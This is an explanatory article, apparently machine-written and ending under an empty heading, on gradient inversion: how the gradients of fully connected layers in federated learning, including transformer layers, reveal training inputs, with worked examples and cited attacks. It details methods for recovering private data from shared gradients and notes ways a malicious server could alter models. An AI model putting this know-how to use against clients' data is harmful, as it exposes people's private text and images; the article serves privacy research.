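# Why gradients of fully connected layers reveal their inputs, and how the leak grows with layer width in transformers

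## Gradients, shared training and the linear layers of a transformer

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, and the gradient is the list of numbers that determines the direction and size of each adjustment. In some forms of shared training, participants send gradients to a central party but keep their data to themselves, assuming that a gradient reveals little about any one photograph or sentence. That assumption fails for fully connected, or linear, layers because the gradient of the layer's weights consists of weighted sums of the vectors that entered the layer. Reconstructing training data from a gradient is called "gradient inversion", and its success depends in part on how many vectors were summed and on the size of the layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, consist largely of linear layers.

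### A linear layer and its gradient

A linear layer takes a vector x of d numbers, the layer input, and returns a vector y of m numbers:

y = Wx + b

Here W is a matrix of weights with m rows and d columns, and b is a vector of m biases. Each of the m outputs comes from a neuron with its own row of W and its own bias, though some models leave the biases out. A neuron multiplies each of the d inputs by the matching weight, sums the products and adds its bias.

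During training, the network makes a prediction and a loss function turns its error into a single number, the loss. The gradient holds one derivative for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The training algorithm then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the step.

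The chain rule, which multiplies derivatives along a chain of dependencies, gives the derivative for any single weight. Suppose the weight in row i and column j rises by a tiny amount. Output i then rises by that amount times x_j, because this weight multiplies x_j, and no other output of the layer moves. Write δ_i for the derivative of the loss with respect to output i. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is therefore δ_i times x_j. Putting all these products in a matrix gives the weight gradient

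G = δxᵀ

with m rows and d columns, like W itself. The vector δ is the error signal, with one entry per neuron, and the training software computes it by working backwards from the loss through the later layers. If x = (2, 5) and δ = (0.1, −0.3), the two rows of G are (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.6, −1.5). Both are multiples of x.

When n inputs pass through the layer in one update, their contributions add up, so G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, derive this form for a batch, a group of examples that the network processes together. Training usually averages the loss over the batch, and they include the averaging factor in the error signals. The bias gradient in their derivation is the sum of the error signals, so with only one input, dividing a row of G by its bias-gradient entry (if nonzero) cancels the unknown multiplier.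 Papers on transformers often write the layer as Y = XW, with one input per row of X. The weight gradient is then the transpose of G, so its column span is the row span of G.

### What the server receives

Federated learning is the usual setting for these attacks. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term for training a shared model on data that stays on people's devices. Their examples were photographs on phones and everything a user types on a mobile keyboard, including passwords. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client computes an update from its own data and sends back only that update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and changes the model accordingly.

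McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if a model's features are a list of the words present, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user entered. They thought dense networks were harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible".

The update can take two forms. In the simpler protocol, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on its data at the weights the server has just sent. In Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, the client takes several training steps and returns the changed weights. A client with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 steps before it returns the weights. The server has the starting weights, so it can subtract them. After one plain gradient step, the difference divided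 by the learning rate is the gradient. After 240 steps, it is a sum of 240 gradients, and the client computed all but the first at weights the server never received. This obscures the relation between update and data, but less so in the first block of a transformer. The vectors that enter that block do not depend on its weights, so every local step adds multiples of the same vectors. *DAGER* (2024), an attack on language models, uses this fact.

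Besides the update, the server has the model's architecture and current weights, because it distributes the model. For a language model, it also has the vocabulary, which is the fixed list of words and word fragments (tokens) that the model can read, and the vector for each token. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the server knows how many sequences the client used and how long each one was; *DAGER* does not need the lengths. Neither attack uses the gradient of the embedding table, which holds the token vectors. That gradient would make part of the task trivial, because only the rows for tokens in the client's text receive a direct contribution from the input side.

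Papers differ on what the server may do with this knowledge. A passive server, which most papers call "honest but curious", follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. In *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020), the attacker may store and process each user's updates separately, but may not alter the architecture or send weights that do not represent the model actually in training. (Under secure aggregation, the server would see only the clients' combined update.) A malicious server breaks these rules to learn more. It could place a linear layer at the start of the network, where the layer input is the raw data. It could also swap two rows of the final classification layer so that the model predicts the wrong labels, which enlarges the gradients.

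Geiping and colleagues consider inversion nearly trivial once the server can choose the architecture. But a server that does so risks detection, because clients can inspect the model they receive. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treats malicious servers as a separate class of threat, citing earlier work in which such manipulations left anomalies that clients could detect. An attack that works for a passive server is more worrying because it leaves no such trace, even where a malicious server would recover more.

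### One token through a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of near-identical blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP. GPT-2 base is a small language model that recurs in gradient inversion experiments. It has 12 blocks and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation.

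To process the word "night" at the end of "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", GPT-2 looks up the token's vector, adds a vector that encodes its position and normalises the result. Three linear layers, the query, key and value projections, each take these same 768 numbers as input and compute the token's query, key and value. Attention compares the query of "night" with the keys of "night" and every earlier token, turns the matches into weights and uses them to sum the tokens' values. GPT-2 does this in 12 parallel heads of 64 numbers each. A fourth linear layer, the output projection, takes the joined results of the heads, and the model adds its output to the vector for "night" from before the normalisation.

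The MLP follows. Its up-projection expands the normalised vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, an activation function bends each of these separately, and the down-projection brings them back to 768. The model adds this result too and hands the vector to the next block. With W written as m rows by d columns, the six layers have these shapes:

| Linear layer | Layer input | d | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections (three layers) | Normalised token vector | 768 | 768 |
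| Output projection | Mixture of values from the attention heads | 768 | 768 |
| MLP up-projection | Normalised token vector after attention | 768 | 3,072 |
| MLP down-projection | Activations inside the MLP | 3,072 | 768 |

Two thirds of a block's weights are in the MLP. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that the fourfold expansion is typical, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 expands vectors from 4,096 to only 11,008 dimensions. After the last block, another linear layer turns the final vector into a score for each vocabulary word or, in a classifier, for each class.

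Tokens exchange information only inside attention. Each of the six linear layers handles every token separately, with the same weights, so each token counts as one input in the sum G. For an image classifier's final linear layer, a batch of 32 pictures gives n = 32. In one *DAGER* experiment on GPT-2, a batch of 32 sentences contained 391 tokens, so every linear layer in every block had n = 391, more than half of d = 768.

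Those 391 vectors represent different things at different depths. In the first block, each input to the query projection depends on one token and its position. From the output projection onwards, the inputs also carry context, which comes only from earlier tokens in a decoder such as GPT-2 and from the whole sentence in an encoder such as BERT. An attacker who recovers a layer input deep in the model must therefore still translate that vector back into words.

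### Three quantities called width

Authors use "width" for at least three different numbers, and a claim about one need not hold for the others. One is the number of neurons m, which equals the number of rows in the weight gradient. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "model width" in this sense and distinguishes it from the input dimension d, the length of each vector to be recovered. In its error bounds for a two-layer network, more neurons make reconstruction more accurate, and a longer input makes it less accurate.

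In a transformer, m and d are hard to vary independently. Doubling the inner size of the MLP doubles m for the up-projection and d for the down-projection. Moving from GPT-2 base to GPT-2 large raises the token vector from 768 to 1,280 numbers and the MLP from 3,072 to 5,120, so both m and d grow in every layer of the block. Comparing the two models cannot by itself show which change mattered.

The third number is r, the inner width of the small trainable modules that people add to an otherwise frozen model, chiefly bottleneck adapters and LoRA. One layer of the module compresses a vector of d numbers to r numbers, where r is much smaller than d, and a second layer expands it again. So r takes the place of m, the output width, in the first layer and of d, the input width, in the second.

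### Scoring a reconstruction

For text, most papers report ROUGE, which measures overlap between the recovered and the true text on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts single words (some papers count tokens) and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. An older attack, which *DAGER* uses for comparison, recovered the sentence about Sarah as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". Six of the nine words are right, which gives a ROUGE-1 of about 67, but only one of the eight word pairs, "last night", is right, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 12.5. A high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 therefore means that the attacker has most of a message's words but not their order, which may still do harm if the message is a medical note.

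A one-word sentence contains no word pairs, so the software behind *DAGER* gives it a ROUGE-2 of zero. For this reason, the attack has a ROUGE-2 of only 86 on one set of short film reviews whose words it recovered perfectly. The order of the sequences in a batch cannot be recovered, because G is a sum. Kalikman and colleagues therefore pair each recovered sequence with a different original, choosing the pairing with the highest total ROUGE-1, before they average the scores. They also report ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts.

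For images, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the average squared error per pixel into decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. PSNR is a poor guide to what a viewer would recognise. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one but had a lower PSNR. LPIPS addresses this by comparing the original and reconstructed images using the internal features of a neural network trained on pictures. Lower is better, but a good average LPIPS score doesn't show that every image in a batch was recovered. Bouros and Liavas describe attacks that reached better average scores with sharper images while returning the same image twice and missing another.

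### Gradient matching

The best-known way to invert a gradient, introduced in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019), makes no special use of linear layers. It starts with random noise in place of the input and the label, runs it through the model and computes the resulting gradient. It then repeatedly adjusts the noise to reduce the squared distance between this gradient and the one the client sent. For text, it adjusts token vectors and finally replaces each with the nearest entry in the vocabulary. The method recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, and it recovered sentences from BERT's gradients with only a few wrong tokens.

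Those results came from randomly initialised networks, and for images Zhu and colleagues had to replace the activation function with a smoother one. Larger batches needed more iterations. When Geiping and colleagues repeated the approach on small images, it averaged 46 decibels on a shallow untrained network and 7 on a deeper trained one. Their variant, which compares only the direction of the two gradients, raised the average on the trained network to 14.

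Gradient matching is a search, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as a bad starting point. Liu and colleagues object to much of the earlier work on defences because, when such an attack fails, one cannot tell whether the defence removed the information or the optimiser got stuck. In the algebraic approach, one works directly from G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ and considers what the gradient determines before considering how to find it.

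## One input: dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

When a single vector passes through a linear layer with biases, the gradient almost always determines that vector exactly. An attacker can recover it with one division per entry, without searching or knowing the label or the loss function.

### The ratio

For one input, the weight gradient is G = δxᵀ, so row i of G is x multiplied by δ_i. The bias gradient supplies that multiplier. If the bias b_i rises by a tiny amount, output i rises by exactly the same amount and no other output of the layer moves. The derivative of the loss with respect to b_i is therefore δ_i itself, and for every neuron with a non-zero δ_i

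(row i of G) / (entry i of the bias gradient) = δ_i xᵀ / δ_i = xᵀ

If the input is x = (2, −1, 3) and a layer of two neurons has δ = (0.5, −0.2), the client sends the weight gradient rows (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and the bias gradient (0.5, −0.2). Dividing the first row by 0.5 or the second by −0.2 gives x.

The later layers, the label and the loss affect this gradient only through δ, which cancels in the division. Any constant factor cancels too. If the client takes one plain gradient step and returns the changed weights, the server doesn't need to know the learning rate to recover the input. It can divide the change in a row of weights by the change in the matching bias. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this ratio the "basic recovery primitive" of earlier analytic attacks, which compute the input from a formula.

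### When the division works

The division requires a layer with biases and at least one neuron with a non-zero error signal. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, state the result for a non-zero bias. But their proof uses only the derivative with respect to the bias, so the result also holds for a bias that still has its initial value of zero.

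The activation function can make an error signal zero. The common ReLU activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's output is negative before ReLU is applied, a small change in it does not affect the loss, so δ_i = 0. If this happens to every neuron in the layer, the layer's gradient is zero and contains no information about x.

In the last layer of an ordinary classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, no entry of the bias gradient is zero. The error signal for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The bias gradient is then (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the position of the only negative entry reveals the label.

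Training makes gradients smaller, as Geiping and colleagues observed, but it doesn't change the ratio, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Noise is more of a problem. An error of 0.01 in a weight-gradient entry becomes 0.02 after division by 0.5 and 0.05 after division by 0.2, and a denominator close to zero makes the result useless. Bouros and Liavas, who compute these ratios for batches, discard neurons whose bias-gradient entry is 10⁻⁸ or smaller in absolute value and weight the remaining ones by the square of that entry.

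### Layers without a bias

Without the bias gradient, the attacker has only G = δxᵀ, which fixes the direction of x but not its length or sign. For instance, x = (4, −2, 6) and δ = (0.25, −0.1) give the same G as the pair in the example above. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) notes that removing the bias is enough to disable the ratio attack, but this protects a photograph only weakly. If pixel values can't be negative, the sign is known, and the unknown length changes only the brightness.

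The missing factor is a single number, and knowing δ_i for one active neuron is enough to find it. Sometimes δ_i can be computed from the layer above. Zhu and Blaschko obtain it from the weights and the loss, for a network without biases that sorts images into two classes. The last layer has one neuron with weights w, input h and score s = w·h, and the gradient of those weights is δh. The server knows both w and this gradient, so it can compute their dot product, which equals δs.

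For the logistic loss, this number depends only on the margin μ, which is the score with its sign flipped if the true class is the negative one:

δs = −μ / (1 + e^μ)

The server solves this equation for μ, computes δ from μ, and divides.

The equation has one solution if the network has misclassified the image, which makes μ negative, and usually two if the network is right. Margins of 0.5 and 2.5, for example, both give about −0.19. In a ReLU network without biases, making an image five times fainter makes the score five times smaller, so an image with margin 2.5 and its fainter copy with margin 0.5 produce nearly the same gradients in every layer. The gradients would be identical if both margins solved the equation exactly. Zhu and Blaschko call such a copy "twin data". When they started gradient matching near the twin, it converged to the twin instead of the real image, which partly explains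 why gradient matching depends so much on its starting point.

### Why one neuron is enough

*Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (Qian, Nassar and Hansen, 2020) proves that a single neuron with a bias in the first hidden layer is enough to recover the input, however deep the network is. The gradients of that neuron's weights and bias are both long products of prediction errors, later weights and activation slopes. The two expressions are the same except that the weight gradient has an extra factor, the input x, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves x.

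This was tested on a network whose only hidden layer had one neuron. The inputs were ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each, and pictures of white blood cells with 230,400 numbers each. The average error per pixel in the recovered images was below 10⁻⁸.

A neuron's gradient can reveal the whole image, even though its output can't, because the gradient contains many more numbers. The output is a single number, while the gradient has an entry for each of the d weights and one for the bias, or d + 1 in total. There are also d + 1 unknowns: the d entries of x and the neuron's error signal.

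A second neuron adds another row to G, which is also a multiple of x. In the example, the second row is −0.4 times the first. With a thousand neurons, G has a thousand rows that are all multiples of x, so it still has rank one. The extra rows help if the gradient is noisy, because the attacker can average the estimates of x from different rows, as Zhu and Blaschko suggest. If the noise is equal on all entries of G and the bias gradient is exact, the least-squares average weights each estimate by its squared bias gradient, as Bouros and Liavas do. Extra ReLU neurons also make it less likely that all of them are inactive for a given input.

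Otherwise, the number of neurons m makes no difference for one input. It matters when several inputs share a gradient, because the rows are then different mixtures of those inputs instead of copies of one input.

### From one layer to a whole network

The idea is older than gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues credit the first proof that gradients reveal the input of a single neuron or linear layer to *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017). That paper also proposed a form of encryption that lets a server add up gradients without reading them, and reported that its overhead was tolerable.

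Geiping and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary networks and loss functions in their Proposition 3.1. The proposition applies when a network contains a fully connected layer with biases and all layers before it are also fully connected, with or without biases. If, for each of these layers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry, then the network's gradients determine its input uniquely.

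The proof starts at the layer with biases, where the ratio gives the layer's input h, which is also the previous layer's output. The bias gradient is the layer's error signal δ, and multiplying it by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix gives the derivative of the loss with respect to h. For an active ReLU neuron in the previous layer, this derivative equals the neuron's error signal, because the slope of the activation is 1. The attacker can therefore divide that neuron's row of the weight gradient by its error signal to recover the previous layer's input, even if that layer has no bias. Repeating these steps recovers the input of each earlier layer, back to the first.

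Suppose the first layer of a small network is the one in the example, but without biases. For this layer, the client sends only the weight gradient, whose rows are (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6). The second layer follows a ReLU and has one neuron, with weights (1, −0.4) and a bias. For the second layer, the client sends the weight gradient (2, 0.5) and the bias gradient 0.5.

1. Dividing (2, 0.5) by 0.5 gives h = (4, 1). Both entries are positive, so both neurons of the first layer are active.
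2. Multiplying the weights (1, −0.4) by 0.5 gives the error signals of the first layer, (0.5, −0.2).
3. Dividing (1, −0.5, 1.5) by 0.5 gives x = (2, −1, 3).

The proof by Geiping and colleagues has a gap when the activation is a ReLU. It requires a non-zero derivative with respect to some output after the activation, but that output may belong to an inactive neuron, whose error signal is zero. Chen and Campbell's version of the lemma adds the condition that the activation's slope must also be non-zero at that neuron. An attacker can check this for a ReLU, because the active neurons are those with positive entries in h.

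### The layer's own input

The ratio works at any depth, but it returns the layer's input vector, which is the raw data only if the layer comes first. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones, so the ratio recovers features that the convolutions computed from the image.

An attacker can still learn a good deal from those features. Earlier researchers had studied how to rebuild an image from the features inside a network. Geiping and colleagues point out that a gradient attack on a classifier with a fully connected last layer is no harder than rebuilding an image from its features, because the attacker can compute the features first and also has the rest of the gradient.

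*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why recovering data from features is difficult. Activation functions such as ReLU destroy information, so no exact inverse exists. The features also often contain fewer numbers than the input, so many inputs fit them.

Each token in a transformer is a separate input to the fully connected layers inside the blocks, so the ratio recovers an input to those layers exactly only if the text is one token long. The final layer of a sentence classifier usually receives one vector per sentence. If that layer has biases and the client trains on a single sentence, the ratio recovers this vector exactly, but not the sentence's words.

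### Going back through convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel or filter, at every position in the image. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a kernel of 3 by 3 pixels fits at 900 positions and covers a patch of 27 numbers at each one. The kernel's weight gradient is the sum over all 900 positions of the local error signal times the local patch. A single picture therefore acts on this layer like 900 inputs, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of patches.

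Weight sharing also leaves the attacker with fewer equations. Six such kernels have 162 weights in total, so their gradient provides 162 equations for 3,072 unknowns. A single fully connected neuron would provide 3,072 weight-gradient entries.

The forward pass can make up for this. If the attacker knows the convolution's output, each value in it gives another linear equation for the image. Qian and colleagues tested this on a network with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers. They used the ratio to compute the convolution's output, then searched for an image that would produce it. Their kernels covered 5 by 5 pixels and moved two pixels at a time, so each produced 256 values, and it took 12 kernels to match the 3,072 values in an image. The average error was 2.4 with one kernel, 0.21 with five, 0.04 with eleven and 0.00019 with twelve.

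Zhu and Blaschko extended the backward steps to networks with several convolutional layers. At each layer, they undo the activation function to get the convolution's output, then combine the forward and gradient equations to solve for the layer's input. If the equations don't determine the input, their method picks the smallest of the best-fitting solutions. They found that the balance of equations and unknowns at the worst layer also predicts how well gradient matching works. In a network with a surplus of 484 equations at that layer, the mean squared error was about 4 × 10⁻⁹. With a shortfall of 405, it was 0.056, and having more parameters in later layers did not help.

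Chen and Campbell count only the independent equations and use gradient matching to choose among the remaining solutions. When the first layer had six kernels of 3 by 3 pixels that moved one pixel at a time, the equations determined the picture completely, and Zhu and Blaschko's method recovered it with almost no error. With six kernels of 4 by 4 pixels that moved two pixels at a time, the equations left 1,470 of the picture's 3,072 dimensions undetermined. The same method then had a mean squared error of 0.035, which Chen and Campbell's correction reduced to 0.005. These figures are averages over only two images. The correction also made the result slightly worse where the equations had already determined the picture.

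In an earlier version of this work, *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Chen and Campbell (2021) tried to get more equations from the weights of the preceding layer. These equations made little difference, and the later version leaves them out.

In all these backward methods, a mistake at one layer distorts the equations for the layer before it. They also have to undo the activation function, which isn't always possible. For example, a zero after a ReLU could have come from any negative number. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, avoid the second problem with a method they first published as *R-CONV* (2024). It needs the activation's slope rather than its input, and for many functions the slope can be computed from the output. For an output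 h, the slope of tanh is 1 − h², and the slope of ReLU is 1 if h is positive and 0 otherwise. The attack computes the features with the ratio, uses them to find the slopes, works out the convolution's error signals and solves the gradient equations for the convolution's input.

On the pictures that Eltaras and colleagues show from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, their attack had a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and took 2.5 seconds. Zhu and Blaschko's method had an error of 0.0056 and took 232 seconds.

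However, relying on gradient equations alone requires many kernels. Each 5 by 5 kernel contributes 25 equations per colour channel, so a picture of 64 by 64 pixels would need 164 kernels in the first layer. For larger pictures, Eltaras and colleagues therefore return to the forward equations in the early layers, which again requires an activation function that the attacker can undo. Reconstructions were nearly perfect at 64 by 64 pixels but worse at 112 by 112.

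The method is also less effective with activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses in its MLPs. As its input decreases from zero, GELU falls slightly below zero and then rises back towards it, so two different inputs can give the same output with different slopes. This makes it harder to work back from one layer to the previous one, but it doesn't affect the ratio within a layer.

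## Several inputs: what the summed gradient still determines

When several inputs pass through a layer in one update, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient usually gives mixtures of the inputs. Suppose that x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) pass through a layer with three neurons, and that their error signals are δ₁ = (1, 2, 3) and δ₂ = (1, −1, 0). The client sends only the weight gradient G and the bias gradient, from which the attacker computes the ratios:

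| Neuron | Entry of δ₁ | Entry of δ₂ | Row of G | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 3) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | (2, −1, 3) | 1 | (2, −1, 3) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0, 6) | 3 | (1, 0, 2) |

The ratio for neuron 3 is exactly x₁, because the error signal of x₂ is zero at that neuron. The other two ratios are not inputs, but the attacker cannot yet tell which of the three is an input.

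### The gradient as a product of two matrices

Let Δ be the m by n matrix whose columns are the error signals, and X the n by d matrix whose rows are the inputs. The sum δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ is then a single product:

G = ΔX

In the example, Δ has the rows (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0). The attacker sees G but neither of its factors. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form with the averaging factor 1/n in front; here Δ includes that factor.

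Each row of G is a combination of the inputs, with the matching row of Δ as its coefficients. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares the inputs to the voices of several people talking at once at a party, and the rows of G to recordings from different microphones, each with a different blend of those voices.

The product form also limits the rank of G, the number of linearly independent rows. Every row is a combination of the same n inputs, so the rank is at most n. It is also at most m and at most d, because G has m rows and d columns. In the example, the rank is 2 because the third row is the sum of the other two.

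The same structure can save bandwidth in distributed training. *Peering Beyond the Gradient Veil with Distributed Auto Differentiation* (2021) observes that when the batch is much smaller than the layer, sending the two factors takes less data than sending their product. For 32 tokens in GPT-2's MLP up-projection, the factors contain 122,880 numbers and G about 2.36 million. A client that wants to keep its data private cannot send the factors, because one of them is X itself.

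### When the rows span the inputs

Every row of G lies in the span of the inputs. The two spans are equal if the error signals are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. In that case there is a matrix L for which LΔ is the identity matrix, and so

LG = LΔX = X

Each input is therefore a combination of the rows of G. In the example, adding rows 1 and 2 and dividing by 3 gives x₁. Doubling row 1, subtracting row 2 and dividing by 3 gives x₂. The attacker can't compute L, which depends on the unknown Δ, but can compute the span from G alone.

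Independence requires at least as many neurons as inputs, m ≥ n, because at most m vectors with m entries each can be independent. If the layer had only neuron 1, G would be the single row (1, 1, 3), whose span is a line that contains neither input. The rows for neurons 1 and 2 together span the whole plane containing x₁ and x₂. The row for neuron 3 is another mixture of the inputs, so it already lies in that plane.

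The error signals can be linearly dependent even when the layer has enough neurons. If δ₂ were (2, 4, 6), which is twice δ₁, every row of G would be a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂ = (1, 2, 4), so the rows would span only a line instead of the plane spanned by the inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, G has the same rank as Δ, so its rows span the same space as the inputs if and only if the error signals are independent. When some inputs repeat, the spans can be equal even if the error signals are dependent.

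*DAGER* states the theorem for the query projection of a transformer and argues that the condition holds for any loss that depends non-trivially on every token. The argument is incomplete because such a loss rules out error signals of zero, but two tokens could still have proportional error signals. The attack's near-perfect reconstructions are better evidence that the condition usually holds in practice.

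Some layers violate this condition. In the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the entries of each error signal sum to zero, as in the earlier example (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so with ten classes, at most nine error signals can be independent, however large the batch.

Inactive ReLU neurons cause a similar shortage, because a neuron that is inactive for the whole batch contributes only a row of zeros. Bouros and Liavas found at most ten active neurons in the second layer of a network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on the small photographs of Tiny-ImageNet. Their attack matches gradients with an added penalty that keeps each layer's reconstructed inputs close to the estimated span. For batches of 32, its linear version had an LPIPS of 0.616 with ReLU and 0.037 with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values. They attribute the difference to the inactive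 neurons. But ten neurons are also too few for 16 inputs, and the attack still reached 0.083 with ReLU for batches of 16, so there may be another cause.

### A thin slice or the whole space

The span in the example is the plane of all vectors whose third entry equals the second plus twice the first. The attacker can use this to test guesses. The vector (1, 1, 1) fails, so it can't have been an input. The vector (1, 1, 3) passes although it wasn't an input either, so passing doesn't prove that the client used a vector.

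The test is useful when n is smaller than d. The span then has at most n dimensions in a d-dimensional space, so its volume is zero. *DAGER* proves that a random vector has zero probability of lying in it. But vocabulary vectors aren't random, and computers round their results, so attacks on language models measure how far each candidate token's vector lies from the span.

That distance shrinks as n approaches d. On average, a fraction n/d of a random vector's squared length lies inside an n-dimensional span. For 16 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, this fraction is 16/3,072, or about 0.5%. For 391 tokens in GPT-2 it is 51%. For 760 tokens it would be 99%, so a wrong candidate would lie close to the span, and a little noise could hide the remaining distance.

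Once n reaches d, the inputs can span the whole space. Suppose the client in the example adds a third input, (0, 0, 1), with the error signal (0, 0, 1). Row 3 of G changes from (3, 0, 6) to (3, 0, 7), and the three rows become independent. Every vector of three numbers is now a combination of them, so every candidate passes the test and the attacker learns nothing from the span. The entries of G still depend on the data, though, and attacks such as gradient matching can use them.

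Even a low-dimensional span does not determine the length of each input, because it constrains only directions, as Kalikman and colleagues point out. In the example, (2, 0, 4) passes the test just as x₁ does.

### Weighted averages of the inputs

The bias gradient removes some of this freedom. For neuron j it is the sum of the j-th entries of all the error signals. Dividing row j of G by this sum, if it isn't zero, gives

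u_j = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

where α_i is the j-th entry of δ_i divided by the same sum. The weights α₁ to αₙ therefore add up to one. Bouros and Liavas state this as a lemma and call u_j an affine combination of the inputs. It is a weighted average, except that some weights can be negative. This happens when the inputs' error signals have different signs at that neuron.

In the example, all three ratios lie on the line through x₁ and x₂. Neuron 1 has weights 0.5 and 0.5, which give the midpoint between the inputs. Neuron 2 has weights 2 and −1, which give a point beyond x₁. Neuron 3 has weights 1 and 0, which give x₁ itself. The vector (2, 0, 4) is not on the line, so the attacker can now reject it.

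With n independent inputs, the ratios lie in a flat set of n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the span. To find this set from the ratios alone, the attacker needs at least n neurons with a non-zero bias gradient. With two inputs, the set is a line. A neuron with the entries 1 and −1 has a bias gradient of zero and therefore no ratio, but its row of G is x₁ − x₂, which gives the direction of the line.

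Bouros and Liavas got mixed results with the affine constraint. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU, replacing the linear penalty with an affine one improved the LPIPS from 0.358 to 0.206 for batches of 64, but worsened it from 0.077 to 0.161 for batches of 16. Each figure is an average over only five batches. When they added noise to the gradients, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Why the inputs stay mixed

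Knowing the span, or even the line through the inputs, doesn't identify the inputs themselves. Take any invertible n by n matrix Q. Since QQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

G = ΔX = (ΔQ)(Q⁻¹X)

The rows of Q⁻¹X are a different set of inputs, and the columns of ΔQ are a different set of error signals, but together they produce the same weight gradient.

If the n inputs are linearly independent and their error signals are too, any two ways of writing G as a product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows differ only by an invertible n × n matrix. *SPEAR* (2024), an attack on batches in ReLU networks, relies on this fact. The attacker uses a standard matrix decomposition to split G into some product LR, where L has n columns and R has n rows. The rows of R and the rows of X are then two bases of the same n-dimensional span, so exactly one invertible matrix Q satisfies X = Q⁻¹R, and it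 follows that Δ = LQ. Finding Q is therefore equivalent to finding the inputs.

The bias gradient narrows the choice. It equals the sum of the columns of Δ, so the columns of ΔQ must have the same sum, which requires every row of Q to add up to one. Many matrices satisfy this. In the example, the attacker could suppose that the inputs were (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (2, −1, 3), with these error signals:

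| Neuron | Error signal for (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | Error signal for (2, −1, 3) | Row of G | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (1, 1, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (2, −1, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | (3, 0, 6) | 3 |

Both gradients match what the client sent. In this version, neurons 1 and 2 give the true inputs and neuron 3 gives a mixture. If the inputs were pixel values, the attacker could reject (2, −1, 3) for its negative entry. But the pair (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (1, 0, 2) has no negative entries and fits both gradients too.

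Even so, the attacker has far fewer values to find. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures contains 49,152 pixel values, while Q has only 256 entries, and the bias gradient leaves 240 of them free. Kariyappa and colleagues stress that the size of this search depends on the number of inputs, not their resolution. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. As *SPEAR++* (2025) notes, a matrix that only reorders the columns returns the same batch in a different order.

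The ambiguity also applies only to the gradient of one layer alone. The attacker knows the rest of the network and can reject candidate inputs that produce the wrong error signals. Zeros left by ReLU, the statistics of natural images or a fixed vocabulary can also help identify the true inputs.

### Reading the number of inputs from the rank

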